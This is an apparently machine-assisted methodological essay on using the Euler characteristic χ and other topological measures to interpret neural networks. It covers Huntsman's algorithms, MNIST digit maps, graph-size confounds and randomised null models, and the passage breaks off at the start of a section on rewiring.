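Huntsman gives two algorithms, both of which also work for networks with skip connections, where χ has a separate value for each length. Both algorithms use the polynomial from the previous section whose coefficients are these values. For the small graph with two hidden neurons, x and y, and an arc straight from s to t, the polynomial was

−q + 2q²

so χ was −1 at length 1 and 2 at length 2.

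The floating-point method treats the coefficients as unknowns. It builds a matrix whose entries depend on the distances between neurons and on a chosen number q, and one entry of the inverse matrix gives the polynomial's value. It repeats this for as many values of q as there are lengths, then solves the resulting equations. In the small example, Huntsman's rule for choosing the values leads to these equations:

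(2/3)χ₁ + (4/9)χ₂ = 2/9

(4/9)χ₁ + (16/81)χ₂ = −4/81

The solution is χ₁ = −1 and χ₂ = 2, as it should be.

When there are many lengths, solving these equations greatly magnifies rounding errors, because the coefficients are powers of a few numbers and form something close to a Vandermonde matrix. The condition number measures how large the magnification can get. *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (Aubel and Bölcskei, 2017) cites a result by Gautschi and Inglese that the condition number is at least (K − 1) × 2ᴷ for any K positive numbers. For equally spaced numbers between −1 and 1, *Stable High-Order Interpolation on the Grassmann Manifold* (2026) reports condition numbers of about 41,000 for 12 numbers and 7 × 10¹⁷ for 40. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a condition number of 10¹⁶ can leave none of them correct.

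A graph of a thousand neurons can easily reach that point. If it has 50 hidden layers of 20 neurons and skip connections of every length, its routes have 51 different lengths, and the condition number exceeds 10¹⁶. Replacing the powers of q with better-conditioned polynomials, as the Grassmann paper does for interpolation, wouldn't solve the problem, because the values of χ are the coefficients of the powers of q and one would have to convert back at the end.

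Huntsman calls such matrices "horribly conditioned" in his code. If the solution isn't close to whole numbers, the code switches to a method that rounds one unknown at a time, and it prints a warning if the result doesn't fit the equations well. These precautions help, but with a badly conditioned matrix, a wrong list of whole numbers can fit almost as well as the right one.

The exact method avoids the equations by starting at t, whose polynomial is 1, and working backwards. The polynomial of any other neuron is minus the sum of the polynomials of the neurons it can reach, each multiplied by q raised to the distance to that neuron. This is the Möbius calculation from the previous section in reverse, and it gives the same polynomial for the small example. The method only adds whole numbers and shifts them to higher powers of q, so there is no rounding as long as the numbers aren't too large.

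For graphs of about a thousand neurons or more, the exact method is the one to trust, provided its numbers stay small enough to be stored exactly. The code stores whole numbers in floating-point format, which is exact only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Eight fully connected hidden layers of 128 neurons, 1,024 neurons in all, would give χ = −127⁸, or about −6.8 × 10¹⁶. The code's final check that every result is a whole number can't detect the error, because adding whole numbers in this format always gives a whole number, even if it's wrong. Checking that no coefficient exceeds 2⁵³ in absolute value, or using a language with integers of unlimited size, would fix this. Sparse graphs like Huntsman's usually have much smaller coefficients.

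None of this affects the digit experiment, because all routes in an MLP have the same length. There is only one equation with one unknown, so either method should give the right answer.

### The maps

Huntsman trained two ReLU networks on MNIST, one with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and one with five. For each cell of the confusion matrix, he computed χ for all 784 pixels and displayed the values as a 28-by-28 picture, with black for low values and white for high ones. The pictures are arranged like the confusion matrix, with blanks for cells that have no images, and a full grid requires 78,400 graphs. All the pictures for a network share one grey scale, trimmed at the extremes.

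Digits are visible in these maps. Huntsman concludes that χ "faithfully captures real structure" and may support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. He calls the experiment a proof of concept and stresses that the numbers of neurons and arcs are the same throughout. He doesn't claim that the maps can classify images or outperform any other method. Most of his paper is about mathematics and algorithms that don't depend on this experiment.

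The evidence for his conclusion is two figures, one for each network. He gives no classification score and no comparison with an untrained network. It is also hard to judge by eye how much of a digit is in a map when you already know from the row which digit to look for.

Huntsman also writes that the maps precisely encode "nonconvex activation geometry". A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where it fires is convex, but neurons in later layers can fire on regions with dents or holes. χ depends on which neurons fire together, so it may well be related to the shapes of these regions. But seeing a digit in a map doesn't test this claim, because the digit could appear there for simpler reasons.

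### How the digit can get in without training

The pixel's brightness appears in every score, but only its relative brightness across the images affects the graph. If a pixel were twice as bright in every image, all its scores would double, but their order would stay the same and so would the graph. In effect, the pixel's relative brightness determines how much weight each image gets. The map is therefore not simply a copy of the average image.

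The weights on the pixel's own connections don't affect which neurons and arcs are chosen, because s connects to all 64 neurons in the first hidden layer regardless. Two pixels with the same brightness in every image therefore get the same χ, even if the trained network doesn't use one of them. The weights into t don't affect the choice either, so the output neuron affects the graph only by determining which images are in the cell.

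This means that the map for a cell with a single image can contain at most two values of χ, one for lit pixels and one for dark pixels, provided that ties are always broken in the same way. For any lit pixel, every neuron that fires gets the same score and every other neuron gets 0. The arc scores for different lit pixels differ only by a common factor, which doesn't change their order, so every lit pixel gives the same graph and the same χ. Dark pixels also share a graph, because all their scores are 0. Unless the two values happen to be equal, the map is a silhouette of the image.

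That would be just as true of a network with random weights. Cells this small are also common in a good classifier's confusion matrix. If a network gets 98% of MNIST's 10,000 test images right, its 200 errors are spread over 90 cells, an average of about two per cell. With two images, the graph depends only on the ratio of the pixel's brightness between them, so the outlines of both are likely to show.

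For a dark pixel, the graph depends entirely on how the program breaks ties. If it always picks the neuron with the lower number, it keeps the first 64 neurons in each layer, and almost every arc starts or ends at the first neuron of a layer. With three hidden layers, this graph has 66 extra routes and χ = −65 + 66 = 1, whatever the network has learned. Random tie-breaking would turn the dark areas into noise. A flat or noisy background contains no information about digits, but it still makes the digit in front of it easier to see.

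In MNIST, 65 of the 784 pixels are dark (zero) in all 70,000 images, according to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019). The reason, according to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), is that the makers of the dataset shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box before centring it in the larger frame. Any single image therefore has at least 784 − 400 = 384 dark pixels. In a larger cell, fewer pixels are dark in every image, and these pixels lie mostly around the border.

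This assumes that black has the value 0. Some people subtract the average brightness before training, which makes black pixels negative, and the scores use the absolute value. Pixels that are dark in every image would then still share a graph, but that graph would depend on which neurons fire most often. In a single-image cell, nearly every pixel would give the same graph, so the map would be blank instead of showing a silhouette.

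Cells on the diagonal contain hundreds of images or more, so their maps don't have to be silhouettes. The digit's shape could still appear in them, because a pixel in the middle of a typical stroke is lit in most images of the class, while one near the edge is lit in only a few. When a pixel is lit in only a few images, many neurons fire on all of them and tie for the highest score, and the arcs between these neurons are ranked by weight alone. χ could therefore vary with how often a pixel is lit, which is roughly what the average image shows. Whether this effect is large enough to explain the maps would have to be tested.

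Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer, have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. For methods that multiply a sensitivity score by the pixel's value, the digit remained clearly visible even with shuffled labels. The effect was especially strong on MNIST, where the background is zero. Huntsman's χ isn't directly multiplied by brightness, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to it, but it is a good reason not to rely on how the maps look.

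### Comparing the maps with untrained networks and average images

The most obvious check is to repeat the experiment with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this for interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features in activations. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they showed that the usual quality scores were similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

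If maps from untrained networks show digits as clearly as Huntsman's do, the digits come from the images and the selection rule, so they aren't evidence that χ detects anything the network learned. If the digits are much fainter or missing, training must help produce the digits in Huntsman's maps.

The untrained networks should use the same groups of images as the trained one. An untrained network's guesses are arbitrary, so sorting the images by its own predictions would change the contents of every cell. Bleher dealt with the same problem by building the untrained networks' complexes on inputs chosen with the trained one. He also found that the complexes varied greatly in size between sets of random weights. For one architecture, five of the 12 untrained complexes were larger than their trained counterparts, and two of the 24 untrained complexes in the whole experiment had no edges. One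 untrained network would therefore not be enough for Huntsman's maps either.

Comparing χ with average images would test whether it adds anything to the pixels themselves. For each cell, one could plot the χ of each of the 784 pixels against the pixel's average brightness, and against the fraction of images in which it is lit. If the points lie close to a curve, the map is the average image with different shades of grey. If pixels with the same brightness and the same fraction have clearly different values of χ, the map contains something else. That could still be a detail of the images, such as which pixels tend to be lit together, so this check can't replace the one with untrained networks.

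When a map from an untrained network shows the digit, the saliency method may still work. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network's map should highlight it too. To check whether similar maps meant that a method had failed, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. The saliency maps, including those from a method that had failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

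The same design would suit Huntsman's maps well. One could compute χ for both networks on the same groups of images, so any difference between the maps would have to come from the networks. If the maps were brighter or more detailed around whichever object the network had learned to name, that would be much stronger evidence than a visible digit. The test is demanding because the selection rule ignores the weights on a pixel's own connections, so the network's task could affect the map only through the hidden neurons' firing patterns and the weights between them.

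A classification score would also be useful, but it needs a baseline. One could split the images of each class into batches, compute a map for each batch, and measure how often a classifier identifies the digit from a new map. The baseline should be the same kind of classifier applied to the average image of each batch, because averages contain a lot of information about the class. Even for single images, choosing the digit whose average image matches best gives an accuracy of about 82% on MNIST, according to the web page *non neural* and the course notes *Machine Learning (Part 2)*. Batch averages would be much easier to recognise, so even a score close to 100% for the χ maps might not mean that they contain anything the pixels don't.

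## Ruling out graph size as the explanation

Huntsman fixed the number of neurons and arcs in his graphs because, in earlier experiments where they could vary, graph size had created an apparent link between topology and the network's mistakes. In those experiments, the logarithm of the average χ for each cell of the confusion matrix was very strongly correlated with the number of images in that cell. Each graph pooled all the images in its cell, and Huntsman explains in a footnote that more images made larger graphs, which alone produced the correlation.

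### How quickly χ grows with size

Three fully connected hidden layers of 10 neurons each give χ = 9³ = 729. With 20 neurons per layer and the same pattern of connections, χ = 19³ = 6,859, which is more than nine times as large. With five hidden layers, doubling the layer width from 10 to 20 multiplies χ by about 42.

The footnote doesn't explain how Huntsman built the earlier graphs, but a simple model shows how pooling could have this effect. Suppose that each neuron fires on a random 10% of images, that the graph keeps every neuron that fires on at least one image in the cell, and that neighbouring layers are fully connected. In a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, we would expect roughly these values:

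| Images in the cell | Neurons kept per layer | χ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1,728 |
| 2 | 24 | 12,167 |
| 10 | 83 | 551,368 |
| 50 | 127 | 2,000,376 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 2,048,383 |

The neurons in this model fire at random, so χ contains no information about digits, yet it grows more than a thousandfold. Real neurons tend to fire on similar images, so a real graph would probably grow more slowly.

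The growth stops after about 50 images because there are no neurons left to add. Most of the correlation would therefore come from the contrast between the ten diagonal cells, which contain hundreds of images each, and the other 90, which contain a few.

### When χ falls as the graph grows

Masulli and Villa (2015), in *The Topology of the Directed Clique Complex as a Network Invariant*, simulated networks with 50 layers of ten neurons. Each neuron was on or off. A few neurons belonged to two layers at once, which created feedback. Connections that repeatedly failed to activate their target grew weaker and eventually disappeared. Masulli and Villa filled in the directed cliques and tracked χ for the whole network and for the active neurons alone.

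In the whole network, the change in χ at each step almost exactly matched the number of connections lost. Among the active neurons, χ fell when their number rose. Masulli and Villa conclude that χ is a good estimator of the level of activity. It may be, but they had to identify the active neurons before computing it, and counting those neurons is easier.

Counting neurons minus connections would give roughly the same two patterns. Removing a connection that isn't part of a triangle raises χ by one. Activating a neuron adds one point but often several connections. For example, suppose half of the possible connections between neighbouring layers exist. With two active neurons per layer, each layer has about two connections to the next, so it contributes about 2 − 2 = 0 to χ. With eight, each layer has about 32 connections to the next and contributes about 8 − 32 = −24.

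Density could also explain another result, though this one is harder to dismiss. Among simulations in which at least 5% of the neurons became active, networks that started with more triangles had more active neurons on average, with a correlation of 0.56. The triangles were counted before any connections had disappeared, so the activity can't have caused them. However, the number of connections from each neuron to the next layer ranged from 3 to 10 across the simulations, and more connections can produce both more triangles and more activity.

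χ rose with size in Huntsman's earlier graphs but fell with size among Masulli and Villa's active neurons, so we can't tell from the direction of a difference in χ whether size caused it.

### Giving every graph the same size

Brain researchers often face this problem because they build graphs by joining regions whose activity is correlated. *Statistical Network Analysis for Functional MRI* (2013) warns that a network's topological properties necessarily depend on its number of edges. According to work by Faust, described in *Empirical Reference Distributions for Networks of Different Size* (2015), even counts of three-point patterns largely reflect a network's size and density.

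van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, give an example from their own laboratory. They recorded the brain activity of 20 people who gripped an object with the left hand, the right hand or both. The graphs differed clearly between conditions, but the differences followed the average number of edges per point, so van Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell whether the arrangement of the edges had changed as well. They compared several remedies and concluded that none is fully reliable and unbiased.

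Huntsman's remedy is to give every graph the same number of neurons and arcs. This rules out size as a direct cause of differences in χ, and it still leaves a lot to find. Kartun-Giles and Bianconi (2019), in *Beyond the clustering coefficient*, examined the surroundings of individual points in large networks. These three examples have the same number of points and almost the same density, which is the fraction of possible links that exist:

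| Network | Points | Density | β₀ | β₁ | β₀ − β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot (social network) | 18 | 0.16 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pokec (social network) | 18 | 0.16 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| California roads | 18 | 0.15 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The disadvantage is that a fixed size may not suit every graph. In schizophrenia, for example, connections between brain regions can be weaker overall. *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks* points out that requiring the same density in patients' and healthy people's graphs can add weak, possibly spurious links to the patients' graphs and remove important links from the healthy people's graphs. The spurious links make the patients' graphs look more random.

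Huntsman's graphs could have the same problem. Suppose that only 40 neurons in a layer ever fire when a given pixel is lit. The graph must include 64, so the other 24 would be neurons that score 0. Each of these also needs an incoming and an outgoing arc, which would score 0 too. The program's tie-breaking rule would then choose more than a third of the layer's neurons. If 110 neurons fire, the graph leaves out 46 of them.

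Fixing the number of edges can also exaggerate small differences. In *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, Hallquist and Hillary (2018) simulated brain graphs for 50 patients and 50 healthy people. They made three regions much better connected in the patients and three others very slightly worse connected. When every graph had the same number of edges, the extra edges at the strengthened regions displaced edges elsewhere. The slightly weakened regions then appeared to differ strongly between the groups, with an average t-statistic of −6.52 (values beyond about ±2 count as significant). When Hallquist and Hillary instead kept every edge above a fixed strength, the average was −1.75.

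This simulation measured the number of edges at each region, so it doesn't show that χ would be misleading. But Huntsman's selection rule creates the same competition. It selects only 128 arcs between two layers, so when one group of neurons has very high-scoring arcs, fewer arcs are selected from the other neurons, even if those neurons respond to two digits in almost the same way.

### Using the same number of images

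Another remedy is to draw the same number of images from every cell before building the graphs. This would have removed the correlation in Huntsman's earlier experiments.

Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, compared zebrafish embryos at 12 stages of development. The data contained between 200 and 6,178 cells per stage, so Lin sampled 200 from each, repeatedly picking the cell farthest from those already chosen. This method takes every cell at the smallest stage but 200 widely scattered ones, including outliers, at the largest. The equal-sized samples therefore differ in spacing, and spacing affects which simplices form. A random draw would avoid this problem.

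Equal sampling from a confusion matrix discards nearly all the images because the smallest cells are so small. If some cells have only two images, cells with hundreds must also be cut to two. A reasonable compromise is to leave out cells with fewer than, say, 20 images and average χ over many random draws of equal size from the rest. However, this leaves out most of the mistakes, which may be the most interesting part.

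Using the same number of images per class also doesn't guarantee graphs of the same size. If images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of a 1, their graphs will be larger even with 20 images of each. This would be a real difference between the classes, but counting active neurons would measure it as well as a topological invariant would.

### Dividing by a reference value

One can also divide each result by the largest value possible for a graph of that size, as is done for some measures of how centralised a network is, rather than change the graphs. For χ, a natural reference is the value for a fully connected graph with the same layer widths. The table shows the effect on two arrangements with three hidden layers.

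| Arrangement | Neurons per layer | χ | χ divided by the fully connected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10 | 729 | 1 |
| Fully connected | 20 | 6,859 | 1 |
| Separate routes | 10 | 9 | 0.012 |
| Separate routes | 20 | 19 | 0.003 |

Division fully corrects for size in the fully connected graphs, but it widens the gap for the separate routes. The larger graph's χ was about twice the smaller one's before division and is less than a quarter of it afterwards. To divide correctly, we need to know how χ grows with size for the arrangement in question, which is usually what we are trying to find out.

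Dividing by the average for random graphs of the same size has a similar weakness. Van Wijk and colleagues studied several measures, including the clustering coefficient, which is the probability that two neighbours of a point are also joined to each other. If points form a ring and each is joined to its ten nearest points, the coefficient is 0.67 for both 100 points and 200. In a random graph with ten edges per point, it is about 0.1 for 100 points and 0.05 for 200. Dividing by the random value gives 6.7 for the smaller ring and 13.3 for the larger one, so the correction creates a size effect that wasn't there.

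It is also safer to subtract the mean χ than to divide by it, because the mean can be zero or negative. In Huntsman's small random graphs, for example, χ is −3 plus the number of extra routes. If these graphs average about three extra routes, their mean χ is close to zero, and dividing by it could give almost any number.

Which quantity one divides also matters. Masulli and Villa plotted χ for the neurons with at least a given number of connections, and divided that threshold by the highest number of connections any neuron in the network had. This puts different networks on the same horizontal scale, but the heights of the curves still depend on size. All the networks they compared had 40 points, so size wasn't a problem there.

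*Statistical Analysis of Network Collections Using Persistent Homology and Functional Data Analysis* (Higgins, Wu and Carey, 2026) builds networks from novels by Jane Austen and Charles Dickens. The points are the 250 most frequent words, and each edge's weight is the number of times two words appear close together. Longer novels have higher counts, so Higgins and colleagues divide every count by the largest one in the same novel. This puts the weights on a common scale, but more pairs of words also have a chance to appear together at least once in a longer novel, and division can't remove the edges this adds.

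One of the methods Higgins and colleagues compared, which doesn't use topology, separated the authors mainly because of two books, *A Christmas Carol* and *Lady Susan*. They attribute this to the books' atypical style. Both books are also much shorter than most of their authors' other novels, so a remaining effect of length could also explain the result.

### Regressing on size

One can also use regression to estimate how χ depends on the number of neurons, arcs or images, subtract the predicted values, and check whether the classes still differ. This uses all the data and doesn't force any neurons or arcs into the graph, but it works only if the estimated relationship is accurate.

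For fully connected graphs with three hidden layers, χ grows as the cube of the layer width minus one. For separate routes, it equals the width minus one. On a logarithmic plot, these are straight lines with slopes of 3 and 1. If the data contain both arrangements, a single fitted line might have a slope near 2. Large fully connected graphs would then lie above the line and large sets of separate routes below it, so the corrected values would still depend on size.

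Regression also works only if the groups include graphs of similar size. In a confusion matrix, the diagonal cells may have about 1,000 images each and the other cells fewer than 20. No correctly classified group is then as small as the misclassified ones, so we can't tell from the data whether a difference in χ comes from misclassification or from the number of images.

Finally, adjusting for size by regression can have the same side effect as fixing the size, where an increase in one place produces an apparent decrease elsewhere. When Hallquist and Hillary kept all edges above a fixed strength and adjusted for density by regression, the average t-statistic for the slightly weakened regions was −6.59, almost the same as with equal numbers of edges.

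Huntsman's question is about how arcs are arranged, so fixing the graph size still seems the best choice, preferably with equal numbers of images. The other two remedies require assumptions about how χ grows, and nobody has tested those assumptions for graphs like his.

### What a fixed size leaves open

Even with graphs of equal size, the number of images can affect χ. Each neuron's score is an average over the images in the cell, so it is less reliable when the cell has few images. Suppose a pixel is either black or fully bright, and a neuron fires while the pixel is bright on 30% of images of a certain kind. With 1,000 images, the typical error in the neuron's score is about 0.014. With four images, it is 0.23, and the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 128 neurons in a layer share these five scores, so many tie, and chance strongly influences which neurons and arcs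 enter the graph.

A graph that depends heavily on chance will probably have a different χ from one that reflects stable preferences. The off-diagonal maps could therefore differ from the diagonal ones even if the network processes both groups of images in the same way. To check this, one could compute χ for random samples of correctly classified 4s, each the same size as the set of 4s mistaken for 9s. If many samples give values similar to those for the mistaken 4s, the small number of images is enough to explain the difference from the full diagonal cell.

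Fixing k, the number of neurons kept in each layer, also hides how many neurons a class uses. A digit that activates 30 neurons per layer and one that activates 100 both get graphs with 64 neurons per layer. Reporting the number of active neurons next to χ would show this difference and how many of the kept neurons never fired.

The results may also depend on k, and Huntsman shows maps only for k = 64. Increasing k adds neurons, but it also makes the graph sparser, because the graph always has 2k of the k² possible arcs between neighbouring layers.

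| k | Possible arcs between two layers | Fraction kept | χ with no extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 25% | −9 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 6.3% | −33 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 3.1% | −65 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 1.6% | −129 |

Raw χ values aren't comparable across different k, but one can check whether the same pixels and classes have the highest χ at each k. At k = 128, the graph includes every neuron, so only the choice of arcs can affect χ. Comparing k = 128 with k = 64 would show how much the maps depend on which neurons are chosen. At k = 2, the graph keeps all four possible arcs between layers, so χ is always 1.

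Studies of brain graphs show why this check matters. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks* cites earlier findings that changing the edge threshold can reverse the direction of a difference between patients and healthy people. Its own analysis uses ten densities. *Graph analysis of functional brain networks* (2014) describes three ways to analyze results across thresholds: test each one separately, add up the measurements, or compare the whole curves. It also warns that a threshold that is too high or too low can make a brain graph look just like a random graph or a regular grid.

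Agreement across several values of k would make a result more convincing, but it wouldn't rule out every problem with fixed size. In Hallquist and Hillary's simulation, the misleading differences appeared at every density they tried.

With two hidden layers, χ depends only on the numbers of neurons and arcs, so the method can't work for any k. There are 2k neurons and 2k arcs, which gives

χ = 2k − 2k − 1 = −1

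for every pixel, class and network. A different fixed number of arcs would only give a different constant. The two-layer case is still useful for testing software, because any variation in the map must be a mistake in the code.

### Checking a reported result

Someone judging a claim that χ, or another topological number, differs between classes could go through these steps in order:

1. Find the number of images, neurons and arcs behind each value. If the study doesn't report them and they could vary, size remains a possible explanation.
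2. Check whether these counts alone separate the classes. If they do, the topological number has to separate them better, or separate graphs with equal counts.
3. If the graphs have a fixed size, find out how many of their neurons and arcs scored zero, and how the program chose among ties.
4. Cut the large groups of images down to the size of the small ones, at random and many times, and see whether the difference remains.
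5. Look for results at several values of k, preferably ones the researchers chose before seeing the maps.
6. If the study compares graphs of different sizes, look for a test of the same structure at two sizes. Higgins and colleagues showed that their method distinguishes sparse from dense random networks when one has 250 points and the other 1,000. But they didn't compare networks of 250 and 1,000 points with the same density, so the test doesn't show that their method ignores size.
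7. If the difference is still there, compare it with what randomised graphs or shuffled labels produce.

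## Choosing randomised comparisons

A null model keeps some properties of the data or network and scrambles the others. If the real result looks like the results from the null model, the properties that were kept are enough to explain it. If it differs, at least one of the scrambled properties matters, but we can't tell which from the comparison. No null model rules out every false explanation, so the choice depends on which one we most want to rule out.

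| Null model | Keeps | Scrambles | False explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted class labels | the network, all activations, the size of each class | which images belong together | chance differences between groups of images |
| Shuffled activations | each neuron's own activations | which neurons fire on the same images | properties of single neurons |
| Shuffled weights | each layer's set of weights | the position of each weight | the overall spread of the weights |
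| Untrained networks | the images and the architecture | everything that training changed | the images and architecture alone |
| Rewired graphs | the number of arcs at each neuron | which neurons the arcs join | graph size and highly connected neurons |

### Turning a comparison into a p-value

The calculation is the same for all five. First choose one number to measure, such as the difference in average χ between two classes. Compute it for the real data and for m scrambled versions, and let b be the number of scrambled results at least as large as the real one. Then

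p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Many programs use b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain the mistake in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If scrambling makes no difference, the real result is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first by luck with probability 1/(m + 1). The error hardly matters for one test but becomes important over thousands. With 1,000 scrambled versions for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by luck, and those p-values would stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests.

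The number of scrambled versions limits how small p can get. With 20 versions the minimum is 1/21, just under 0.05. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses 999 rewired gene networks, for a minimum of 0.001. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a study of a fly's nerve wiring, instead checks whether the real result lies outside the range of five scrambled networks per comparison. It warns that the real network would be the highest or lowest of the six one time in three by chance.

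### Scrambling labels or activations

Permuting class labels means pooling the images of two classes, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and rebuilding the graphs. Because the groups keep their sizes, a difference in χ caused only by one class having fewer images will also appear in the permuted versions.

This is a weak test of a claim about what a network has learned. Images of a 4 and a 9 have different pixels, so almost any number computed from those pixels, such as average brightness, could pass.

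Shuffling activations means reordering each column separately in a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. In the three-neuron example at the start, u and v were active on images 1 and 2, and w on images 3 and 4. After a shuffle, u might be active on 1 and 3, v on 1 and 4, and w on 2 and 3. Each neuron is still active on two images, but no two images now activate the same set of neurons.

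Every later step has to be repeated for each shuffle. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a toolkit for studying networks of brain cells, repeats both the preprocessing and the persistent homology, then compares the longest intervals. It uses recordings made over time, so it shifts each neuron's record in time by a random amount, instead of shuffling it, to preserve the neuron's pattern of activity. For images with no order, shuffling is enough.

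Shuffled activations are also a weak comparison. Neurons in any network are correlated, and shuffling breaks those correlations, which spreads the points over more dimensions. This alone can change the number and length of loops, even if the real cloud contains no notable ring. A stricter comparison would use random points with the same averages and pairwise correlations as the real activations.

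Another option is to rotate the activation space at random, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists as a null model. A rotation leaves the topology of a point cloud unchanged, but for an activation graph it would test whether the result depends on the individual neurons.

### Shuffled weights and neural persistence

Neural persistence is a good example of a topological measure that turned out to depend mostly on something simpler. Bastian Rieck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a measure of a network's complexity that requires no data. It divides the absolute value of every weight by the largest one in the network, then finds each layer's maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of strong edges that topological uncertainty also uses. For a layer,

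neural persistence = √(1 + sum of (1 − w)²)

where the sum runs over the weights w in the tree. Rieck and colleagues divide this by its largest possible value, so that layers of different sizes are comparable, and average over the layers.

Suppose that a layer joins three neurons to three others, with four weights of 1 and five of 0.2. If the four large weights join two neurons on the left to two on the right, they form a loop, so the tree can use only three of them and two small weights, which gives √(1 + 2 × 0.64) = 1.51. If the large weights form a chain, the tree uses all four and one small weight, which gives 1.28. The result therefore depends on both the arrangement of the weights and their values. Raising the small weights to 0.6 in the first arrangement lowers the result from 1.51 to 1.15.

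Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested which of the two matters in practice. They first trained linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, 20 on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters). They then shuffled each classifier's weights and recomputed its neural persistence. Shuffling changed the value by much more than the differences between random starts, which were generally under 0.02, so the arrangement of the weights had an effect.

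However, when they compared classifiers trained on the same collection, the logarithm of the variance of the weights explained about 99% of the differences in neural persistence. The large weights in these classifiers fall on the same pixels, so the arrangement of weights hardly differs between them. A measure that depends on arrangement can still provide almost no information about it in a particular comparison.

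In networks with two to four layers of weights, shuffling mainly affected the first layer. The difference was significant in 60 of 72 tests on that layer, but in none of the 144 tests on later layers. About seven of those 144 should have been significant by chance, so the tests were probably too strict. They treat each shuffled layer as independent of its original, even though both have the same weights. A paired test would be more sensitive, but most of the changes were under 0.02, so any effect it found would be small.

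Rieck and colleagues used neural persistence to decide when to stop training. Girrbach and colleagues found that the variance of the weights works about as well. Using variance stopped training two epochs (passes through the data) later on average, with slightly better accuracy.

### Untrained networks

Training usually changes how widely a network's weights spread, so the untrained networks suggested earlier for the digit maps usually have a different spread from trained ones. Shuffling the trained weights keeps their spread. If trained networks differ from untrained ones but not from shuffled ones, the spread is enough to explain the difference.

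*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In one experiment, simple classifiers learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Words such as "terrible" still carry information about sentiment after a random network has processed them. The later layers showed an upward trend, so a larger experiment might find an effect of training.

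Another option is to randomise only part of a network. In another experiment, the researchers kept a language model's trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomised all the later layers. They then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 and trained layers raised it slightly, so most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. For a digit classifier, keeping the first trained layer and randomising the others would show whether the later layers add anything.

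### Rewired graphs

The usual way to rewire a graph is to pick two arcs at random, say a → b and c → d, and replace them with a → d and c → b. If either new arc already exists, the swap is skipped. Every neuron keeps its degrees, meaning its numbers of incoming and outgoing arcs.

A graph randomised with too few swaps is still close to the original. De Clerck, Van Utterbeeck and Rocha (2024), in *Comparative analysis of graph randomization*, cite a recommendation of about 100 swaps per edge. In one of their examples, a network of people and crimes, a related method found no significant links in part of the data at its default setting. With more exchanges, its results resembled those of the other methods.

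In an MLP, both arcs must come from the same pair of neighbouring layers, or the swap would create a connection that skips a layer. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes a similar problem in a connectome, a map of a brain's wiring. Unrestricted swaps created shortcuts that the real network lacks, from smell receptors to neurons that carry movement commands.

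Rewiring a weighted graph also moves its weights. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, separate the two effects in networks whose fixed connections come from brain scans:

total effect = effect of wiring + effect of weight placement

To find the first term, they keep the real wiring but reassign its weights by the same rule as in the rewired graphs, then average over many reassignments. Across 200 adult brains, the real networks scored 0.98 standard deviations above the rewired ones on a prediction task. With the weights reassigned, the advantage was 0.70, so weight placement accounted for 28% of the original advantage. Under two other rewiring rules, the shares were 56% and 75%. Averaging is necessary because a single reassignment adds noise of about one standard deviation.

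This correction applies to graphs with weighted edges, such as those of Gebhart and colleagues. Huntsman's χ does not depend on the weights once the arcs have been chosen, so rewiring his finished graphs changes only the wiring.

### Can rewiring be too strict?

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) got opposite answers from two null models. The study used an AI system to test 141 hypotheses about models trained on gene expression, the activity levels of genes in cells. One model, scGPT, represents each gene as a vector at each of its 12 layers. The study took 350 genes at a time and added up the lifetimes of all the loops in the point cloud of their vectors.

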